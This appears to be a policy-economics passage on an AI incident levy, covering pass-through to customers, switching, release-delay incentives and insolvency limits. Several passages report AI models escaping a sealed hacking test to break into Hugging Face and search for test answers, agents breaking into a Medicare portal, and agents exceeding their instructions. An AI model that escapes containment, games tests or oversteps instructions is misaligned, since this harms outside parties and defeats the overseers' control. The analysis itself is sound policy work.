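Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, studied two fee increases that affected only some products on Amazon's marketplace. Sellers passed on about 45% of the increases to consumers and bore the rest, whereas Langenmayr and Muddasani found that sellers passed on the digital services tax in full. Competition from products without the higher fee may have held prices down in Tsai's study. The two studies also cover different periods and products, which may explain some of the difference.

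### The range for one developer and for all

If one developer had to pay a levy on its revenue, these cases suggest it would pass on roughly 5% to 50% of the levy to customers. The low end comes from refineries and Staples, which sell almost the same goods as their rivals, and the high end comes from large Belgian manufacturers. A small developer with a specialized product might pass on nearly all of the levy. The 14% in the two-seller example falls within the 5% to 50% range. The range would be higher for a fixed charge per subscription.

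When a charge applies to every seller that customers could turn to, sellers usually pass almost all of it on to customers. Refiners passed on an estimated 96% and Belgian manufacturers about 100%, and US cement producers also passed on industry-wide costs in full. Langenmayr and Muddasani's estimates for France, Spain and the UK are higher, but Amazon bore a share of the Italian tax, so a large platform may absorb part of a common charge.

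Much of this spread comes from how easily buyers can switch to an untaxed product. A tax on all US refineries would leave foreign fuel untaxed, and its predicted pass-through was only 32% because buyers can easily replace American gasoline with imports. Chicago's tax on ride-sharing companies left taxis untaxed, but few of Uber's customers switched to them, and the measured pass-through was above 100%.

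Market power is a less reliable guide to how much sellers pass on. Large Belgian firms passed on less of their own costs than small ones did, but Amazon seems to have passed on less of the tax in Italy, where its market share was relatively low. These results could both be right, because the Belgian one concerns a firm's own costs and the Italian one a tax on several platforms. Knowing only a developer's market share would therefore not help much in predicting how much of a levy its customers would pay.

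## How AI customers and products differ from workers and jobs

An employer passes on the unemployment insurance (UI) tax by paying workers less, while a developer would pass on an incident levy by charging customers more or giving them less for the same price. The table matches each part of the UI case to its counterpart in the AI case, and the last column shows how each difference would probably affect how much of the levy developers pass on. The baseline is the finding that workers bore little of their own firm's UI tax.

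| UI tax | Incident levy | Main difference | Probable effect on pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Developer | Some developers lose money, and others earn most of their profit elsewhere | Could go either way |
| Worker | Customer | A customer can use several suppliers at once | Lower where switching is easy |
| Wage | Price | Wages rarely fall, but developers set a new price with each model | Higher |
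| Layoff | Incident | A layoff harms the firm's own worker, while an incident often harms an outsider | Lower |
| Benefit | Compensation | The money may go to people who are not customers | Lower |
| Payroll | Revenue | The UI tax is close to a fixed fee per job, while the levy is a percentage of the price | Lower |

The last row follows from the rule that sellers pass less of a revenue levy on to customers when each extra sale costs them little. The other rows depend on how AI customers and developers behave.

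### How readily software companies switch

Software companies usually buy AI through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to a model, and they pay by the token. Many use OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. A buyer there can switch models by editing one name in its code.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the best estimates of how these customers respond to price. It compares daily sales on OpenRouter between companies that run the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at different prices, which holds the model's quality constant. A host that charged 1% more sold about 1.1% fewer tokens. The standard error is 0.22, so the true figure could be from about 0.7% to 1.5%. Some of this response comes from OpenRouter's software, which sends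 more requests to cheaper hosts when customers don't choose a host themselves.

This response is weak for identical models, but it covers only day-to-day changes, and more customers would have time to switch over a year. If Alder has chosen its most profitable price and running the model costs half of that price, its demand elasticity must be about 2, because at a lower elasticity it would gain by charging more. A 1.5% price increase would then reduce its sales by about 3%, which is the break-even point for passing on the whole extra levy.

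Customers can use many suppliers, but few divide their work evenly. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms in data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service up to mid-2025 used a single model in a given month, and most of the rest gave over 90% of their work to one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data. Customers resemble workers in this respect, since most workers have one employer at a time.

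AI customers often change their main supplier. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading version's share of revenue halved within about 12 weeks. Newer versions from rival developers took four fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none of it. In programming, a leading version lost half its share of tokens in nine weeks. In role-play this took seven months, and in translation the share did not fall.

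An earlier study by Demirer and colleagues found less movement of users between developers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its early users came mostly from the previous Sonnet model. But the study covered only the 20 days on either side of the release, while Zhang and colleagues followed each version for up to a year.

These results suggest that customers leave for a better model much more often than for a slightly cheaper one. If so, Alder could raise its price by 1.5% without losing many customers while its model was competitive, but would risk losing more just after Birch released a better one. There is little evidence on price, however, because developers of closed models (those that keep their weights private) rarely change their prices, so there are few chances to see how customers respond.

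Long conversations may make it harder for customers to switch suppliers. Suppliers store text that a model has already processed and charge much less to reuse it, so a customer who leaves loses that discount. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) sent identical conversation histories to a current supplier and a new one. At 100,000 tokens, the new supplier counted the same text as 1.38 times as many tokens and charged about 20 times the current supplier's discounted rate per token. But when neither supplier had the text stored, the new one was 44% cheaper. A company could therefore finish its open conversations with its current supplier and start the next ones with the new supplier at no extra cost.

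### Subscribers and large companies

Individual subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, often $20, so a 1.5% increase would add 30 cents. Two surveys give very different impressions of how subscribers would react to a price increase.

In late 2025, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. If these responses scaled in proportion to the price increase, a 1.5% rise would cause about 2% of subscribers to leave and another 1% to move to cheaper plans. Nearly 60% of those leaving would go to a competitor, close to the half assumed in the two-seller example.

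In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,999 US users to choose between hypothetical plans. Each extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, so raising the price of a $20 plan by 25% would lower its share by only about 5 points.

The difference probably comes from the questions. Awan and colleagues asked directly about a price increase, which invites people to object, and recruited mainly from technology forums. Zou's respondents had to weigh price against three other features. Neither survey measured actual payments, and many subscribers might not notice 30 cents.

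Zou also found that four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only 43% regularly used different assistants for different tasks. One user interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Gemini for hobbies because Claude would need a day of "taming" to learn the same preferences. Employers or schools usually pay for Microsoft's Copilot. According to Zou, only 28% of people with a paid Copilot plan pay for it themselves, compared with 79% for ChatGPT.

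Large companies have more to lose by switching. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists the connections to other software, the access permissions and the internal tests that a company would have to set up again. Zhang and colleagues also expect large companies to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, although their data do not include large companies.

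Staying with Alder would cost a customer little. The Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, reports that firms expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. If a company with 1,000 employees spent all of that on Alder's products, a 1.5% price increase would cost it about $31,000 a year. Retesting its systems on Birch's model could easily cost more.

A long contract at a fixed price would protect such a customer from price increases until renewal. But *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a report that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract. Without one, Anthropic could raise their prices sooner, and they could also leave sooner.

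### Each new model resets the price

Pay adjusts slowly, which helped keep firms from shifting the UI tax to workers, but AI prices for a given level of quality keep falling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of quality falls by about 70% a year.

At that pace, the price falls by 1.5% in less than five days. Alder could recover the extra levy by making each price cut five days later than it otherwise would have, and no customer would see an increase. An employer could likewise give a smaller raise, but if pay normally grows by 3% a year, holding back 1.5% would take six months.

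The fall in price comes almost entirely from new models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a closed model changed in only 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open models. New closed models often start at the price of the model they replace, as Claude 4 Sonnet did. If Alder does the same, the levy is more likely to slightly reduce how much the new model improves on the old one than to raise its price.

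Fast price changes let developers pass on the levy sooner, but competition can still limit how much they pass on. If Birch's next model offers 1.5% more for the same money, a customer who compares models carefully will see the difference. The speed of price changes should therefore raise pass-through most when all developers pay the levy, or when customers do not compare closely.

### Charges that no price list shows

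Customers can't predict what a task will cost from the token price alone, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Taboga's July 2026 figures include the cost of running one standard set of tests on each model. Token prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model and developer | Input price | Output price | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
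| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI, China) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher output price than Claude Opus 4.8, but running the tests on it cost 8% less. Kimi K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the tests on it cost only 29% less.

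A developer can therefore charge more by making its model write or reason at greater length. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a supplier that chooses both the token price and the default amount of reasoning. A user can accept the default, change it or leave. At any given price, the user will accept either a range of defaults or none, so a supplier can often change the default without losing the user.

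This is an expensive way to recover a levy. If running the model costs Alder half of what it charges, Alder would have to make its model use about 3% more tokens to recover 1.5% of revenue, and customers would pay about $2 for every $1 recovered. Unless the extra reasoning improved the answers, an open price increase would cost customers less. A dishonest supplier could avoid the production cost by billing for tokens it never generated. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) presents an audit that outsiders can use to look for such overbilling.

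With a monthly subscription, tighter usage limits work better for the developer. Suppose a $20 subscriber costs Alder $10 a month to serve. If the extra levy is 30 cents, cutting average use by 3% would offset it. If Alder does this through a cap, only heavy users lose anything. Alder could also send easy questions to a smaller model, which lowers its costs while the price and perhaps the product name stay the same.

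Large customers often negotiate discounts, so Alder could offer 18.8% off at renewal instead of 20%. On a list price of $100, the customer would pay $81.20 instead of $80, an increase of 1.5%. A study based on published prices would record no pass-through in any of these cases.

### Paying for someone else's protection

Workers may accept slightly lower pay in return for the benefits that their firm's tax pays for. AI customers would pay Alder more for a compensation fund only if they expected the fund to pay them or save them money.

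Weil points out that buyers of ordinary products are usually the people those products might hurt, so they demand safety. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never chose to use it. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, the victim was a government agency that had not asked for the agent's work. OpenAI's customers would have gained nothing from a fund that paid the agency.

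Customers seem willing to pay for their own protection. In Zou's survey, users valued a guarantee that no person would read their conversations at $11.20 a month, more than half the price of a $20 plan. The figure rose from $9.45 for non-sensitive tasks to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. These are stated values, and only 18% of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The survey did not measure what users would pay to protect strangers.

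The clinic chain is an intermediate case. Its patients are not party to its contract with Alder, but they can sue the chain. If the fund's payments to patients reduced the chain's legal bills by 20 cents for each dollar of levy, the chain could pay Alder 20 cents more and be no worse off. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public agencies look for a supplier that will cover their legal losses and that they can hold liable. Such customers would value a fund that paid claims they would otherwise face, but would have little reason to pay for one that compensated only people who could never have sued them.

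A high rate might also put customers off. If the authority published its rates, the chain could see from Alder's 2% that Alder had a worse record than Birch. A chain worried about its patients might then want a lower price to stay with Alder, rather than accept a higher one. Customers who face none of the risk would have less reason to care. The UI tax has no close equivalent to this effect, because job applicants rarely know a firm's tax rate.

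### Suppliers outside the levy

A levy limited to large US developers would leave customers with many alternatives. According to Taboga, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of the tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026. By July their share had fallen to 23%. Their traffic nearly tripled over those six months, so their share fell mainly because new work went to other models. A developer that raised its price might likewise keep its existing customers but miss out on new ones.

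Measuring the shift in tokens overstates the shift in money, because the alternatives are cheaper. A 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. A customer who has stayed with a closed model despite that gap is unlikely to leave over another 1.5%. But some customers are always close to switching. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

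For those customers, the levy would work like the tax on US refineries that foreign refineries escaped, where predicted pass-through was only about a third. Pass-through would be higher among customers who cannot use the alternatives. A company can download an open model and run it on its own servers, but it gets no support and has nobody to sue. Chinese suppliers are also legally required to cooperate with state intelligence, which rules them out for many banks and public agencies.

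Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on API use alone could encourage companies to build AI in-house. They think this is unlikely if the rate is low, because most companies would spend far more on development than they saved in tax. Open models would be harder to cover. The authority could charge the companies that host them, much as a government taxes imports, but it would have to decide whether a company that adjusts a downloaded model counts as its developer. If the host paid for incidents caused by a flaw in the original model, the levy would also not fall on the firm best able to fix it.

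### Developers with losses and developers with other products

Several leading developers lose money. Peterson reports that in 2025 Anthropic had operating losses of more than $8 billion on nearly $4.6 billion of revenue. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030. Such firms would not necessarily have to pass on a new charge, because their losses come largely from research and computing that they would pay for whatever prices they set for customers. An extra charge of 1.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would have been about $69 million, less than 1% of its loss.

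A developer that keeps its price low to attract users is putting growth ahead of current income, so it would probably absorb a small levy. This could change quickly if investors stopped covering its losses. The developer would then raise prices or cut free use, and might blame the levy for increases it would have made anyway.

Computing commitments also make a levy harder to pass on. According to Peterson, Anthropic has committed to at least $518 billion of infrastructure over about a decade and must pay roughly 80% of that even if the infrastructure goes unused. A developer with spare capacity under such a contract has almost no additional cost for each sale, so it would be profitable to pass on almost none of a revenue levy. A developer at full capacity has little reason to change the price that keeps it full. It could raise the price without leaving capacity idle only if it was turning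 customers away, as Moonshot AI was when it paused new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3.

Ramzanali contrasts unprofitable AI companies with Alphabet, Google's parent, and others that earn large profits from infrastructure and from products that include their AI. Alphabet can easily afford the levy, but its search profits do not change the most profitable price for its AI. The levy also would not give it a reason to raise its advertising prices.

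A company with many products can reduce a levy on AI revenue by choosing where that revenue appears. Suppose it sells office software for $20 a month and an AI assistant for another $10. With a 2% levy on AI revenue, it owes 20 cents a month per customer. If it sells both together for $30 and assigns $5 to the assistant, it owes 10 cents and the customer pays the same. A levy on the company's entire revenue would prevent this but would also charge it for products with no connection to the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer other products, so they would have less room to shift revenue this way.

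### Predictions for each group of customers

The predictions in the table are inferences, since nobody has observed customers under an incident levy. For a charge on Alder alone, predicted pass-through for each group falls within the 5% to 50% range found for other sellers. Sellers should pass on more of a common charge, but high margins limit how much. If running costs are half the price, the two-seller model gives a pass-through of 33% to 45% for a common revenue levy, depending on how similar the products are. Sellers that set prices by adding a fixed percentage to their costs would pass on the whole levy.

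| Customers | Extra charge on Alder alone | Charge on all large US developers | Where it would probably appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies buying through an API | 5% to 20% | About a third or less, because open models escape | Smaller improvements for the price |
| Large companies with AI built into their systems | 20% to 50% | Half or more | Smaller discounts at renewal |
| Clinics, banks and public agencies | Up to 50%, or all of it under a reimbursement clause | Half or more | Contract terms and prices |
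| Individual subscribers | 10% to 30% | A third to a half | Usage limits, then monthly prices |
| Free users | No payment | No payment | Tighter limits, weaker models or more ads |

The prediction for software companies is the least certain. They can leave most easily, which suggests low pass-through, but the measured response to price is weak. The prediction for clinics could be wrong in the opposite direction if a published rate scared them away. Free users bring in no subscription revenue to levy, but Alder might still cut back their service to save money. They may be the largest group. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that over 98% of ChatGPT users paid nothing, although about a third of the ChatGPT users in Zou's US sample had a paid plan.

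To test these predictions, an authority would need the prices customers paid, after discounts, for several months before and after a change in Alder's rate, which it could compare with Birch's over the same period. For API customers, it would also need to run the same tasks on both companies' models every month and record the tokens used, the total cost and the share of correct answers. For subscribers, it would need usage limits and records of which model answered each request. Contracts with large customers would show whether reimbursement clauses had shifted the cost without changing the price. Counts of customers who left, and where they went, would show how much business Alder lost by raising its prices. A developer could measure how customers respond to higher prices more cleanly by offering randomly chosen new customers a price 1.5% higher.

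## When a levy would change what is deployed

A developer that can pass little of an extra levy on to customers has a strong reason to avoid the next one. It can do so by changing what it releases, when, and to whom. The table lists the main decisions for a levy charged at one rate on all of a developer's AI sales.

| Decision | How it could prevent incidents | How the levy bill would respond |
|---|---|---|
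| Release date | More time to find faults | Nothing to pay on a model until it goes on sale |
| Amount of testing | More faults found | No change unless testing prevents a rated incident |
| Staged or restricted access | Fewer people exposed to an undiscovered fault | Lower at first, because sales are lower |
| Refusing risky uses | No incidents in those uses | Falls no more than if the developer refused safe uses worth as much |
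| Price by use | Fewer risky tasks at a higher price | Unchanged if a doubled price halves the tasks |
| Publishing the weights | Keeping them private lets the developer withdraw or fix the model | Nothing to pay, because nobody buys the weights |
| Keeping a model for internal use | No incidents among customers | Nothing to pay, because the developer sells nothing |

A levy based on sales would therefore not cover the release of weights or internal use. Published weights can cause harm for years, and the developer cannot recall them. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make a developer that published weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by modified versions. A levy authority could instead charge a fee or require a deposit when a developer publishes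 weights.

A developer's internal use of its models can also harm outsiders. CSIS describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability in a sealed environment with the safety guardrails off. The models escaped through an unknown flaw and searched for the test's answers. The incident involved no sale by OpenAI, and Hugging Face had no contract with it.

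An authority could count such an incident against OpenAI and raise the rate on its other products. That would work for a company with large sales, but a developer that sold nothing would owe nothing. If the authority ignored internal incidents, a high levy might encourage developers to keep their riskiest models for their own research.

### What a month's delay is worth

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue and a new model ready to sell. Waiting a month for more testing would cost it $250 million in margin (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) but would cut the chance of a rated incident by 20 percentage points. An incident would raise the developer's levy rate for three years.

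If the rise is 1.5 points, the developer would owe an extra $300 million a year, or $900 million in all. Waiting saves 20% of that on average, which is $180 million. That is less than the $250 million cost, so the developer releases the model. If the rise is 2.5 points, the extra levy is $1.5 billion and waiting saves $300 million, so the developer waits. The rise at which it would be indifferent is

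break-even rise = cost of delay / (fall in probability × yearly revenue × years)

= $250 million / (0.2 × $20 billion × 3) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

This leaves out price increases, but in the two-seller example they offset only about 2% of a revenue levy on one firm. It also assumes that the developer cares only about the levy. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even rise, in percentage points |
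|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| Future payments discounted at 10% a year | 2.5 |
| Future payments discounted at 30% a year | 3.4 |
| Delay cuts the chance of an incident by 30 points | 1.4 |
| Delay cuts it by 10 points | 4.2 |
| Delay cuts it by 1 point | 41.7 |
| Revenue doubles each year after the first levy payment | 0.9 |
| Letting a rival launch first costs another $200 million | 3.8 |

The discount rate measures how much less a developer cares about a dollar it will pay later. With yearly payments and a 10% discount rate, the 2.5-point rise saves about $249 million, slightly too little to justify the delay. If a slow rating process put off each payment by another year, the break-even rise would reach 2.8 points. A startup that badly needs cash might discount the future at 30% or more, for the same reason that cash-constrained employers seem to ignore next year's unemployment tax.

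The result depends most on how much testing lowers the chance of an incident. Another month of testing might catch many ordinary faults but lower the chance of a rare disaster by one percentage point or less, and no plausible rate would then justify the delay. Each extra month also tends to help less than the one before. If a second month cut the chance by only 10 percentage points, the 2.5-point rise would justify the first month but not the second.

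Developers would also have to estimate these probabilities before release, and optimistic developers would wait less often. If a developer believed testing would cut the chance by 10 points when the true figure was 20, it would expect testing to save only $150 million under a 2.5-point rise.

### The value of being first

The $250 million cost depends on whether the developer loses a month's margin or only postpones it. On OpenRouter, a leading model's share of revenue halves in about 12 weeks. If a model's margin falls at that rate, its first month brings in about 22% of its lifetime margin. A model that earns $250 million in that month would earn about $1.1 billion in total.

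If the decline starts whenever the developer releases the model, waiting a month postpones the whole $1.1 billion. At a 10% discount rate this costs about $9 million, and a rise of less than 0.1 points would justify it. But if rivals' launches cause the decline, it will happen on the same dates even if the developer waits, and the developer will lose the $250 million. The OpenRouter data suggest that the second case is closer to the truth, since rivals' newer models took most of the lost share.

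Competition can lead two developers to release now even when both would be better off if both waited. Suppose that releasing now brings a developer $100 million of new business and takes another $150 million from a rival of the same size, which faces the same choice. With a rise of 1.5 points, waiting saves each developer $180 million in expected levy but gives up $250 million, whatever the other does, so both release. The $150 million that each takes from the other cancels out, leaving each with $100 million of new business and $180 million more in expected levy. Each would have been $80 million better off if both had waited.

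Any rise between about 0.8 and 2.1 points has this result. A rule that made both developers wait would help them, but a levy of that size would not change what either did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favors a rule of this kind. He suggested that new legislation could let a federal center decide when developers must pause training (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

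### Releasing to a few customers first

A developer can also restrict a release rather than withhold it. Suppose it sells the model only to selected customers for the first month and keeps $100 million of the margin, so the restriction costs $150 million. Those customers find many of the faults, and the chance of an incident falls by 15 percentage points.

The break-even rise for this restricted release is about 1.7 points, lower than for a full delay. Under the 2.5-point rise, the developer would now choose the restricted release, which leaves it $75 million better off than immediate release, compared with $50 million for a full delay. A full delay becomes the best choice only above 3.3 points, where the extra 5 points of safety are worth another $100 million. At many levy rates, then, the main effect might be to change who gets a model first.

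Restricted release would become even more attractive if the levy exempted incidents in small trials, and less attractive if it charged in full for every fault that selected customers found.

### Charges that a developer could not pay

A company is judgment-proof if it does not have enough money to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose an incident would add $500 million to a developer's levy, and delaying a release would cut the chance of that incident by 20 percentage points. The delay would save a company that could pay in full an expected $100 million. If a startup would go bankrupt after paying $100 million, the delay would save its owners only $20 million. If the delay costs $30 million, the startup will release without waiting, while the richer company will delay.

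Weil points out that the largest possible AI disasters would cost far more than any AI company's assets are worth, and that judgments above that value "deter nothing". An incident levy has the same weakness, and deters even less if it rises only after a disaster, when there may be no company left to charge. An insurer collects premiums beforehand, so even a company that could never pay for the harm pays part of the expected cost. Weil's partial remedy for liability is to award punitive damages for near misses, when the developer can still pay. A levy could also charge for near misses, but only if developers did not hide them.

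Limited assets can also encourage some kinds of care. A startup that spends its last $10 million on testing gives up little if an incident later bankrupts it, since its creditors and victims would have taken that money anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Beard for this argument, but notes that the effect matters less when the harm is unlikely.

According to the article, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid a sudden $20 billion bill on their mid-2025 finances. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Many startups probably could not have paid it, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed if investors put in more money. Those finances have since changed. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It can now raise money by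 selling shares to the public, though a disaster would lower their price just when it needed to sell.

In the example, a 2.5-point rise in the levy costs $1.5 billion over three years, which is much less than $20 billion and the same as Anthropic's copyright settlement. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay the settlement from its own balance sheet. OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks, about $300 million, would pay only a fifth of that amount. But the lack of insurance does not make these companies judgment-proof. They would have to use their own or their investors' money, which gives them more reason to prevent the incident than if an insurer paid.

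A cap on the levy rate limits incentives even for rich developers. Suppose the cap is 3%. A developer that pays 0.5% can face a rise of up to 2.5 points, which is enough to make it delay a release. A developer that already pays 2% because of an earlier incident can face a rise of only one point. Waiting a month would save it $120 million, less than the delay would cost it, so it releases. The cap therefore weakens the incentive most for developers with bad records, unless another incident also keeps them at the high rate for longer. The authority could prevent this by raising the cap, but more companies would then be unable to pay the levy.

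*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* ultimately expresses doubt that judgment-proofness is the industry's main problem. Its author guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. The article gives more weight to the race for market share, which often seems a more immediate threat to a startup's survival than a rare disaster.

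### Charging for scale when care is hard to see

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a crude charge could be useful even if an authority cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. Insurers can base premiums on things they can easily check, such as the size of a company's operations and the sectors it serves. Such premiums give a company little reward for being careful, but they make risky work more expensive, so the company does less of it. The article says competition probably leads developers to deploy too much as well as to take too little care, and a crude charge could correct the excess deployment.

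Suppose a developer earns $40 million a year from agents in clinics, and the agents cause an expected $60 million of harm to other people. Safeguards that cost $15 million would cut the harm to $20 million. The table includes only the developer's earnings, the cost of safeguards and the harm. The levy moves money from the developer to the authority, so it does not change the total.

| Charge on clinic use | What the developer does | Total gain or loss |
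|---|---|---|
| None | Sells without safeguards | −$20 million |
| Flat $60 million | Leaves clinics | $0 |
| Equal to expected harm | Adds safeguards and stays | +$5 million |

The flat charge achieves most of the improvement in this case, but the table leaves out what the clinics gain. If the agents are worth $30 million more to the clinics than the clinics pay for them, the totals become $10 million with no charge, zero with the flat charge and $35 million with the accurate one. The flat charge is then worse than no charge, because it drives out a useful product that the developer could have made safe.

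The argument is therefore strongest for uses that bring customers little benefit compared with the harm to others, and for harms that developers do not know how to prevent. It is weaker when cheap safeguards exist. An authority might then do better to require them, as cyber insurers do when they refuse to cover companies without multi-factor login. The authority would only need to check whether the safeguards were in place, which is easier than estimating how much harm they prevented.

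Charging by incident record is meant to avoid this problem, but a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, so the levy is almost as crude as a flat charge for those risks.

### Rich firms and uncharged rivals

A large charge might protect the companies that can best afford it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that compulsory insurance could have this effect, because the largest developers could meet the requirement through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, while smaller developers might find no insurer willing to cover them. A levy would not require anyone to find an insurer, and one set as a percentage of revenue would take less from a smaller company. But a startup with six months of cash would spend a sixth of it during a one-month delay, and one more incident could push its rate to the maximum.

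Evidence from the oil industry suggests that a rule favoring large companies can also reduce harm. The article cites Boomhower's 2019 study of a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small producers cut output and did less environmental damage, and most of the production they gave up went to larger companies with better environmental records. Larger AI developers may not be safer, though, since they often have the most powerful models.

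A delay can also send customers to rivals that are not subject to the levy. Suppose a developer's delay cuts the chance of an incident by 20 percentage points, but its customers switch to an uncharged model and raise the chance of an incident there by 12 points. The expected number of incidents then falls by only 0.08. If the uncharged model is much less safe, the expected number could rise.

How many customers leave would depend partly on the developer's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. Customers who want the best model would mostly go to other US developers, which would face the same levy. Those who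 want an adequate model at a low price can already use a Chinese one.

### Products that companies withdrew

In other industries, liability and insurance costs can drive products off the market, sometimes including useful ones. In the early 1980s, American parents sued manufacturers over brain damage that they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. Two of the three main suppliers stopped selling it in 1984, and health officials asked doctors to postpone some booster shots so that infants could have the remaining doses. Later research did not support most of the claims. If an authority wrongly attributed incidents to AI developers, a levy could likewise drive out products that had caused little harm.

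Congress moved most vaccine claims to a compensation program in 1986 and later funded it with a tax on each dose. The tax varied with the expected injuries from each vaccine. It was originally $4.56 for a combined vaccine that covered whooping cough and 6 cents for a similar one that didn't. Every manufacturer of the same vaccine paid the same rate. Companies continued to supply vaccines under this tax. They could add a known cost to their prices more easily than the cost of unpredictable lawsuits, which suggests that a levy with a published formula would cause fewer withdrawals than open-ended liability.

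The evidence on light aircraft is less clear. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. Yearly US shipments of private and business aircraft fell from almost 18,000 in 1978 to about 900 in 1994. That year Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna later resumed production. But recessions, fuel prices and a large supply of used planes had also reduced demand. Stopping production could not free Cessna from claims over planes it had already sold, but it could prevent the decades of possible claims that would come with each new plane.

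Withdrawing insurance can also stop an activity almost completely. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so most tankers stopped taking the oil and Iran's exports plummeted. A developer can pay a levy and continue operating, so a levy would have a similar effect only if the rate exceeded the developer's margin, or if customers refused to buy from a developer charged a high rate.

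Moderate costs may encourage new products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 1993 study of US manufacturers by Viscusi and Moore. Low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, perhaps because companies redesigned their products to be safer, while very high costs were associated with less.

### Releases held back without a levy

Developers have also restricted AI models without a levy to prompt them. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a group of technology companies (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting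 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model, the first time it had published such a report without also selling the model.

An incident levy might have given Anthropic little extra reason to restrict the model. The main danger was that hackers would use the model to attack other companies, and an authority would often struggle to prove which model a hacker had used. Without that proof, it could not raise Anthropic's rate. Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do, before there was an incident to count.

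Both Anthropic and OpenAI held back more models later in the year. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorized behavior. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions.

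In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Johnson reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Separately, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay, so a charge based on past incidents would not have prompted it either.

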